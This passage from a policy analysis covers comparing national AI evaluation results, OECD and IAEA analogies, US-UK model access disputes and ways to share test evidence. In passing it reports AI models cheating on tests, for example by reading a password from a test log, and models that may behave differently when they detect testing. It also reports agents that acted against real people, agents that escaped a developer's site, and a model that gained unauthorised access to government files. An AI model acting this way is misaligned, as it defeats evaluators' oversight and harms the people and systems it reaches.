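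They completed their first guidance document in July 2026. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates two parts of a test that earlier discussions of "comparability" tended to mix:

- Scoring should always be the same for every model, with the same criteria and the same graders.
- Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. If the aim is to find out the most a model can do, testers may need to adapt them to each model.

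The second rule means that two countries following the guidance could legitimately get very different scores, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Each would have to state its aim, so readers could see that the scores measure different things. Under the guidance, testers should also record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, since tuning on the final questions can inflate a score.

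The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade on its own. It leaves out the interpretation of results, as well as the agent tests, red-teaming and uplift studies on which most declarations about hacking and weapons depend. It recommends ways to prevent and detect cheating but doesn't say how to score a run in which a model cheated, so it would not have resolved the threefold estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

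### When a gap between two scores is credible

Testers usually publish a score with a *standard error*, a measure of how far chance may have moved the score. It accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs, but not for differences in the harness, the scoring rule or the team's skill. A comparison between countries needs another term for those differences, τ (tau), which is the typical gap between two testers' scores for the same model after allowing for chance.

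Two results, *x*₁ and *x*₂, differ credibly only if the gap between them is large compared with the combined uncertainty:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(SE₁² + SE₂² + τ²)

By convention, a ratio of about 2 or more counts as large. Suppose, in an invented example, that one country finds that its model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks and another finds that a different model solves 60%, with standard errors of 5 points each and a τ of 15 points. If the testers ignore τ, the combined uncertainty is √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 points. The 15-point gap is 2.1 times as large, so they would announce that the second model is better at hacking. With τ included, the uncertainty is √(25 + 25 + 225), or about 16.6 points, and the ratio falls to 0.9, so the gap could easily come from the testers' methods.

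More runs would not help much, because even if they reduced both countries' standard errors to zero, the ratio would rise only to 1. With the original standard errors, the two scores would have to be about 33 points apart for the difference to be credible. The countries could learn more by reducing τ, for example by exchanging harnesses, than by spending the same money on extra runs.

Testers must also define τ consistently. If the 15 points measured how far a single tester's scores typically fall from the average of all testers, each of the two scores would carry that error. The formula would then need 2τ² instead of τ², and the ratio would be only 0.7.

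Governments often care more about whether a score is above a threshold than about the gap between scores. If the threshold in this example were 50%, one model would be below it and the other above, and the two governments might treat them differently. A τ of 15 points for the gap implies an error of about 11 points in each score from method alone, or about 12 points once the standard error is included. The first score is 5 points below the threshold and the second is 10 points above it, so neither is precise enough to establish which side its model is on.

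When one institute tests both models, most of the variation between institutes (τ) disappears because the harness and scoring are the same. CAISI's ranking of DeepSeek V4 Pro below American models is therefore more reliable than a comparison of its score for one model with a foreign institute's score for another. A shared set-up can still suit one model better than another. In the Network's hacking tests, a higher level of randomness would have hurt one model's performance and hardly affected the other's.

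Nobody appears to have a good estimate of τ for dangerous capabilities. The Network's main figures measure disagreement between AI judges and people, which is only one part of the difference between institutes. Until someone measures the rest, governments should treat modest gaps between national results as inconclusive, even when each country reports a small margin of error.

### Common standards or varied tests

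Supporters of common standards want τ to be as small as possible. The largely Chinese World Internet Conference report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". UK AISI makes a similar case for the Network's guidance. Groups on both sides of the main political divide in AI want this, even though they don't work on it in the same body.

A common test would also save effort, because a developer could run one agreed set of tests for ten countries and small institutes could use tests they couldn't afford to build. Translation for the third exercise covered about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. Without common tests, a company could advertise the most favourable country's result, and buyers would struggle to tell whether the other countries had used a harsher method or found a real problem.

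The main argument against a single test is that developers would train for it. Even a developer that never saw the questions could learn their style from public examples and the results of earlier models. The Network warns in its guidance that a model trained on a benchmark's format may score higher on that benchmark than on unfamiliar questions. Training for ten different national tests, several of them secret, would be much harder.

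Different tests also catch different faults. If every country had used the puzzle with the wrong file name, they would all have recorded the same false failures, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability that a model really has. If three countries run the same test with the same blind spots, the chance that at least one finds the ability is still about 60%, but it rises to 94% if their tests are fully independent.

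The tests would not be fully independent. CAISI used an agent from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source test software, to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the Network's hacking exercise used Inspect with a version of one benchmark that CAISI had built. A hidden fault in this shared code could affect several countries' results at once. Sharing code reduces τ, but it also removes some of the protection that supporters of variety want.

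Countries also differ in what they need to know. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should test whole applications because those are what people use. A common standard for testing models alone could miss faults in an application's tools or filters. English-only tests would have missed much of the weakness against jailbreaks that the second exercise found in other languages.

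Standards can also favour the countries that write them. CAISI said in February 2026 that it would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high-quality measurement. That is normal for a government agency, but China, which isn't a member of the Network, has reason to be wary of rules the Network writes.

The two aims conflict less if countries standardise the method and keep their own questions. Canada's institute proposes a similar approach, in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. Other countries could then judge whether a test was sound without being able to leak or copy it.

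Institutes could also compare models without sharing questions if each ran its tests on the same few reference models. An institute would then report that a new model was "stronger than reference model B and weaker than C", rather than that it scored 60%. British and American estimates of GLM-5.2's hacking ability already agree reasonably well when measured in months behind closed models. Such rankings lose some detail and won't work if a new model is stronger than all the references, but they depend less on the difficulty of each country's tasks.

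### How the OECD made chemical tests acceptable abroad

Governments faced a similar problem with chemicals in the 1970s. A company that wanted to sell a chemical in several countries might have to repeat the same animal and laboratory tests in each, which cost a lot and did not improve safety. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

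Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new chemical in Germany. The system works in four steps:

1. OECD members agree on a written method for each kind of test, such as whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria.
2. A Japanese laboratory runs the test by that method and follows the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern matters such as records, equipment and staff responsibilities.
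3. Japanese inspectors visit the laboratory and audit its studies.
4. German regulators must accept the data and can't demand a repeat of the test simply because it took place abroad.

Germany still decides for itself what the data mean. It may restrict a chemical that Japan allows because it accepts less risk or expects people to use the chemical differently. Similarly, South Korea could accept the French institute's score for an AI model but decide for itself whether the score crossed a threshold. Countries could then use each other's measurements without first agreeing on a definition of "Critical".

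Countries outside the OECD can also join the system, as India and Singapore have. This suggests that an arrangement for AI could begin with the Network's members and later admit others that met the same rules. China is not in the Network but could join later under this model, though the politics would be much harder for hacking tests than for tests on bacteria.

The comparison with chemicals is limited because an AI model, and the best way to test it, can change within weeks. A chemical has a fixed composition, so a ten-year-old result can still be valid. The Network took about seven months to turn its December 2025 discussions into guidance on the simplest kind of test. An agreed AI test could be out of date before many countries had adopted it.

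Chemical tests can also be public, since publishing them doesn't change how a substance performs. But an AI model can be trained on a published test, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. AI regulators would therefore have to agree on a method while keeping some of the content secret, which the OECD system doesn't require.

The third step is probably the hardest to copy. Data from a Japanese laboratory are credible in Germany because inspectors have checked the laboratory and other countries review the inspectors. No comparable system exists for AI testers. The Network's guidance lists the records evaluators should keep, but nobody checks that they keep them. Even good records wouldn't show that a test was demanding enough.

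Countries can still reasonably aim to accept each other's results for the parts of AI testing that are most like laboratory chemistry. Automated question sets with fixed scoring are already close to this standard. Agent tests of hacking might reach it once countries agree on how to treat token budgets and cheating. Red-teaming depends too much on individual skill for another government to accept a "nothing found" result without checking who did the work and how.

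### Trials that would measure the spread

Much of this dispute persists because nobody has measured τ. The Network's members could measure it without any developer's permission by each testing the same open-weight model in two rounds. In the first round, all of them would use the same tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule. In the second, each would keep the tasks and scoring rule but use its own methods to get the best performance it could from the model.

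A large spread in the first round would point to technical faults, such as differences in how the institutes run the model. A small spread in the first round and a large one in the second would mean that differences in elicitation skill were the main cause of the spread. These results would tell governments whether to spend money on shared software or on training and access. If both spreads were small, governments could start accepting each other's scores on similar tests.

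The spread between institutes' results can be estimated more precisely when more institutes take part. With only three, as in the Network's hacking tests, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With all ten members, the range narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times. Repeating the exercise with several models would narrow it further and show whether the institutes rank the models in the same order even when their scores differ. A Chinese laboratory could run the same trial and publish its results without joining the Network.

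A second trial could test whether a variety of tests finds more than a common test does. Researchers would train a model to have a harmless but hard-to-find skill, such as solving an unusual kind of puzzle only when asked in a certain way. Half of the institutes would look for it with a common test and half with their own tests. If the institutes using their own tests collectively found it more often, that would be a good reason to keep several national tests, even if that made τ larger. If the common test did as well, governments could standardise further and lose little.

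## How test evidence could reach an international body

No international body has a right to receive the results of government tests on frontier AI models. If UK AISI finds that a model is more capable than its developer declared, the institute can tell the developer, the British government and any ally it chooses, but it has no international duty to report the finding.

Governments built the existing international forums for purposes other than collecting test evidence. Members of the International Network share methods and run joint exercises voluntarily. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises existing research and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can require anyone to hand over test results. Both cover only non-military AI, so results from a military agency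 such as the NSA might fall outside their remit even if the US government volunteered them.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to report risks and incidents, and independent experts to assess how well companies manage those risks. UK AISI was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the governor of the Bank of England has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models. As reported so far, none of these proposals would give any body the right to see test results. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist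 scheme", according to Business Standard.

### What the United States and China have agreed to exchange

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The White House did not say when the channel would start. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would disclose.

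An incident channel would report that a model had already broken into a system, while a test before release checks whether it could, but both need some of the same procedures. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which would be a start on the American side.

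In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can exchange methods without revealing results. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Public accounts of the meeting don't appear to mention sharing test results.

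Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks September's modest agreement may be about as much as the current relationship can support. Later events fit his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

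### The case for an agency modelled on the IAEA

Countries that build no frontier models have the most to gain from an international agency. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia had no right to inspect the model beforehand, and most other countries whose networks a model can reach have no such right either. An agency could get test evidence for all of them, including those that could never afford their own testing institute.

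Rival governments also have little reason to believe each other's tests. If the US government announced that an American model was below a dangerous level, the Chinese government would wonder what it had left out, and the US would wonder the same about a Chinese announcement. A body with staff from both countries, or from neither, might produce a finding that both governments could use.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would promote research, spread the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safety rules. National institutes would run the first evaluations and strengthen their network, while governments would agree on safeguards at international summits. The agency would start monitoring compliance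 and trying out inspections of data centres only later. One advantage of this gradual start is that the agency could begin by receiving reports, without needing powers of inspection.

Belfield would let only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips, to give countries a reason to join. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip ban would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on nuclear equipment. It would put little pressure on the United States, though, since American companies design most of those chips. Access to the chips would be a real reward for China, but the US government would have to reverse its current policy to offer it.

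### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check that the declaration is *correct* (the stated amounts are accurate) and *complete* (the country hasn't left anything out).

Correctness is mostly a matter of accounting. For each plant, inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

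(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. Inspectors weigh the containers, analyse samples and find 89.6 kg, so 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements are typically off by 0.3 kg, the gap could easily be measurement error. It is also far below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

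Checking that a declaration is complete is harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been checking declared material for years. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. In countries that accept it, inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. In 1992, samples from North Korea had already indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

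For AI, a correct declaration would give each model's true capability level, and a complete one would list every model, including those that only employees use. Government tests can help check whether the declared levels are correct, but they can't reveal models that nobody has disclosed.

The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. Removing plutonium from a plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

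Capability is also harder to measure consistently than nuclear material. Two competent AI testers can get very different scores for the same model, whereas two competent laboratories will get nearly the same mass for a piece of plutonium. UK AISI described its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A model's effective ability can rise after an inspection if someone builds a better harness for it, but the amount of plutonium in a sealed container doesn't increase.

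The IAEA model also has a political problem. The treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would most need to inspect those two countries, because they build most frontier models. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

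Nuclear inspection methods transfer better to computers than to AI models. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. Such checks would help find undeclared training, but they wouldn't show what the resulting model could do. Belfield says his plans would be much less compelling if developers could train frontier models with far less computing power or spread training over many small sites. An agency like the IAEA could probably learn to account for the hardware, but it would still depend on the contested methods of today's testing institutes to judge capability.

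### The case for keeping tests national and sharing with allies

Opponents of an international agency can argue that it would put sensitive test material at risk. Questions about biological weapons may be classified, and a log of a successful cyberattack may include details of flaws that nobody has fixed. An agency with staff from many countries would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its own staff might report to their home governments. Allies such as Britain and the United States, by contrast, already have staff with security clearances, secure networks and decades of practice in sharing intelligence.

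National governments can also act faster. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, while an international agency that needed the consent of dozens of members might take longer than that to agree on who should run the test. The agency could also only report a worrying result, whereas a government can respond through its police, courts and regulators.

The IAEA shows that an international body can keep secrets, since its inspectors see confidential details of nuclear plants and the agency publishes mostly general conclusions. But its inspectors can measure plutonium without knowing how to build a better bomb, while an AI agency would have to understand a model's most dangerous capabilities to test for them. The risk from a leak would therefore be greater.

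Sharing evidence among allies, however, does nothing to reassure China about American models or the United States about Chinese ones, and an unverified declaration could do the most political damage between those two countries. Britain's experience in 2026 suggests that even a close ally's access isn't secure.

### Washington's request and the British tests

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI or telling the institute why. The company said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access to the model. It added that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

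On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

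UK AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra for the system card OpenAI published when it released the model that month. Either US agencies had reviewed Astra first, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

Neither the request nor Executive Order 14409, which makes American pre-release review voluntary, appears to have obliged the companies to keep models from Britain. But Business Standard noted that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year, so the company had good reason to comply. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is likely, but Anthropic declined to comment, and Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed.

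The request became public the same week Burnham was at the United Nations, offering Britain as an "honest broker" that could help write a single set of global standards. British officials played down the request while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington to change course.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded. Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so at that point only the British side had confirmed it. UK AISI later tested pre-release versions of both Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which supports Narayan's statement.

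*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that Washington restored access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The true gap was longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. UK AISI may still have lost less testing than a gap of that length would imply, because it had paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident in August and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October.

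Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Supporters of national control can point out that the allies resolved their disagreement within weeks, far faster than anyone could negotiate a treaty. But Britain has the best-funded government testing institute in the world and an unusually close relationship with Washington, and a country with neither would have had much less to bargain with. An international agency would be just as vulnerable to losing access unless a treaty obliged the United States to grant it.

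### CAISI stops publishing

A government can also hold back its own institute's findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

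In June there were reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing, but it published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's publications had stopped. The order may have taken effect late, or it may not have covered Chinese models at first. In the second case, officials in Washington rather than the testers would have chosen which assessments foreign readers saw.

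Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to help the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. But if the White House can decide whether a result becomes public, it can probably also decide whether an ally or an agency receives it.

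### What a tester could share

Testers have options between total secrecy and handing over a model. The table lists five kinds of evidence they could share, from least to most revealing.

| Evidence | What the recipient could verify | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the threshold | Whether the tester agrees with the declaration | Little beyond the fact that the model is or isn't dangerous |
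| Scores with intervals and test conditions | The arithmetic, and whether the test met an agreed standard | How strong the model is, and which tools and budgets bring that out |
| Transcripts | Whether successes were genuine and whether faults caused the failures | The questions in those runs, working attacks, and text on which a rival could train its own model |
| Test questions | Whether the tasks match the threshold; the recipient could also run them on other models | The whole test, on which developers could then train, and any secret weapons knowledge in it |
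| Access to the model | Most claims about ability, through new tests | Dangerous answers, or the model itself if the recipient gets a copy |

Which kinds of test evidence are most dangerous to share can vary. In hacking tests, the transcript of a successful run may contain a working attack on real software, making it more dangerous than the question that led to it. Access to the model also ranges from a few supervised queries on the developer's servers to a full copy of the model's parameters.

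Scores with their test conditions seem the best evidence to share first, because other governments can compare them. Verdicts are the easiest to share but the least useful, since thresholds differ and some are secret. UK AISI has shown that a tester can publish scores and conditions without obvious harm. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI's account of Zero Energy gave the median cost, time and token use of a successful attack, and listed the faults and missing defences in the simulated network.

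A record sent to an agency could look like the one below, which is for an invented model called Heron 4. Its developer has declared that Heron 4 takes over a certain type of network in fewer than 5% of attempts, with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 4, pre-release checkpoint; the agency holds a hash of its parameters |
| Tester and access | A national institute; 15 working days; safeguards off; on the developer's servers |
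| Task | Take over a simulated company network with no planted route and no active defenders |
| Set-up | Standard harness; 100 million tokens per run; no human help |
| Result | 2 successes in 20 runs (10%, with a 95% interval of about 3–30%) |
| Cheating | 1 further run found a password in a test log; the tester counted it as a failure |
| Known faults | One operating-system protection switched off |
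| Reference model | An older public model succeeded in 0 of 20 runs on the same set-up |
| Verdict | Inconclusive |
| Valid until | 90 days after the test, or any change to the parameters or tools |

Heron 4 succeeded twice as often as its developer said it would, but the record doesn't refute the declaration. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least twice in 20 runs about 26% of the time. If the tester had counted the cheating run as a success, the result would have been 3 in 20, and the lower end of the interval would have risen to about 5%, the declared limit. An agency that received only the word "inconclusive" would not know how close the decision was or that it depended on a scoring rule.

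The agency can also use the record to decide what to ask for next. If the tester ran the task 100 more times and the success rate stayed at 10%, the interval would narrow to about 6–17%, which would contradict the declaration. The extra runs would cost about $17,000, based on the median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

The agency could not tell from this record whether it was true. The institute might have made 40 attempts and reported only the 20 that suited its government. To rule that out, the agency would need transcripts, or some technical proof that nobody had removed any attempts from the record.

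### Legal and commercial barriers

Classification is the biggest obstacle to sharing American results. Even a score alone could reveal something about the NSA's secret benchmarks to a foreign government that knew how the same model did on other tests. The US government can share classified material with trusted governments under security agreements, but it would almost certainly not share it with an agency that employed Chinese or Russian inspectors.

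Developers also restrict what an institute can share. Because testing in Britain and the United States is voluntary, an institute usually has to accept confidentiality terms before it receives a model, and those terms are mostly private. An institute that passed a transcript to an agency without permission might not receive the next model. Governments could ask developers to agree in advance that certain fields, such as those in the Heron record, may go to named recipients. A developer could still refuse, but it would have to do so before anyone knew the result.

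Some of the evidence is also commercially valuable. A transcript can reveal how a model reasons and uses its tools, and a rival with enough transcripts could train a model on them. The score itself can matter to a company about to raise money.

Under American export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, so an international inspector at a developer's office in San Francisco might need a licence. Such limits can appear quickly, as the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models did. The November rules on remote access to advanced chips could cause a similar problem for foreign testers who rent American computing power, depending on who they are.

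The EU has the most explicit rules on passing evidence abroad. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they collect, including frontier developers' safety files. They may share confidential information with *regulatory authorities* of non-EU countries, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

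The provision's wording doesn't seem to cover UK AISI and CAISI, which are not regulators, or an international agency, which is not an authority of another country. The AI Office can discuss methods with other members of the International Network, but it probably could not show them an unredacted Model Report. The EU would need the developer's consent or a new legal basis to send such files to an international agency.

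### Sealed tests, hashed results and joint testing

Some of these barriers are partly technical. Before testing begins, an institute could seal its questions in a file and send the agency only their cryptographic hash. If a dispute arose, a cleared inspector could open the file and recalculate the hash. A match would confirm that the institute hadn't swapped in easier questions after seeing the model, but not that the original questions were good.

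Results need more care because there are only a few possible verdicts. Anyone who received the hash of the word "reached" could hash each option and see which one matched. To prevent this, the tester has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Several countries could then send in hashed results on the same day and reveal them together, so that none could adjust its score to match an ally's.

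Hashes could also limit how many transcripts an agency needs to read. The tester would commit to the whole set, and the agency would then choose some at random. The hashes would show whether those transcripts had changed since the tester committed to them. If someone had doctored 5% of a large set before sealing it, a random sample of 60 would include at least one doctored file about 95% of the time, though the agency would still have to recognise it. A tester could also leave an embarrassing run out of the set. To detect this, the agency would need the developer's own record of how many runs its servers had carried out, sealed in the same way.

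Joint testing on the developer's premises would address the most sensitive issue, access to the model. Testers from two or more governments would watch the same runs on the developer's machines, and the model would never leave the building. They could see for themselves which checkpoint was running, how long each attempt lasted and why it failed. However, the developer might see the secret test questions as they passed through its computers.

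Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for warheads. Britain and Norway developed an *information barrier*, a device that measures an object behind a screen and shows inspectors only whether it matches the owner's declaration, without revealing its design. For AI, a sealed computer could load the developer's model and the government's questions, run the test and release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it. This method would also suit fixed question sets much better than agent tests, in which people need to read the logs to find out what went wrong.

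Where the tests take place also affects safety. After its agents acted against real people in August, UK AISI tightened their internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reviewed how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new international agency would have to reach at least that standard before it could safely run a model with its safeguards off. Using developers' own sites would not guarantee safety, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one. At first, an agency would probably do better to send observers to experienced institutes than to build its own laboratory.

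Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could lead research on such verification tools because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Several other institutes already use UK AISI's test software, which would make a common record easier to produce. China may find Britain less convincing as an "honest broker", given how easily Washington interrupted Britain's access.

### Trials that would settle the dispute

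Governments could test both sides' assumptions with few resources. Supporters of an agency assume that outsiders could catch a false declaration from evidence that countries would be willing to share. Opponents assume that such evidence would either be too limited to be useful or reveal too much.

A trial with open-weight models could check both assumptions without any company's permission. Several institutes would prepare 40 records like the one for Heron 4, and the organisers would secretly falsify half of them, for example by dropping failed runs or swapping the checkpoint. One review team would see only verdicts, a second would also see scores and conditions, and a third would see all of this plus sampled transcripts. If the team with scores and conditions caught most of the false records, an agency could do useful work without secret questions or access to models. If even the team with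 transcripts missed most of them, an agency that received only paperwork would give governments false confidence.

A separate team of attackers would receive the same material and try to reconstruct the test questions, or train a small model to do better on the test. This would measure how much information leaks at each step, which both sides now mostly guess. Chinese and American researchers could take part, since the models would be public and the questions harmless.

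The case for relying on allies will depend more on what Washington does. If UK AISI receives every major American model before release for the next two years, including during at least one serious disagreement between the two governments, voluntary sharing will seem much more reliable than it did in September 2026. Another unexplained gap would be a strong argument for a treaty. For the United States and China, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is the closest thing to a trial. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two governments agreed to test the same public model separately and compare the records, they would learn more than they would from another statement of principles, and neither would have to reveal anything about its unreleased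 systems.
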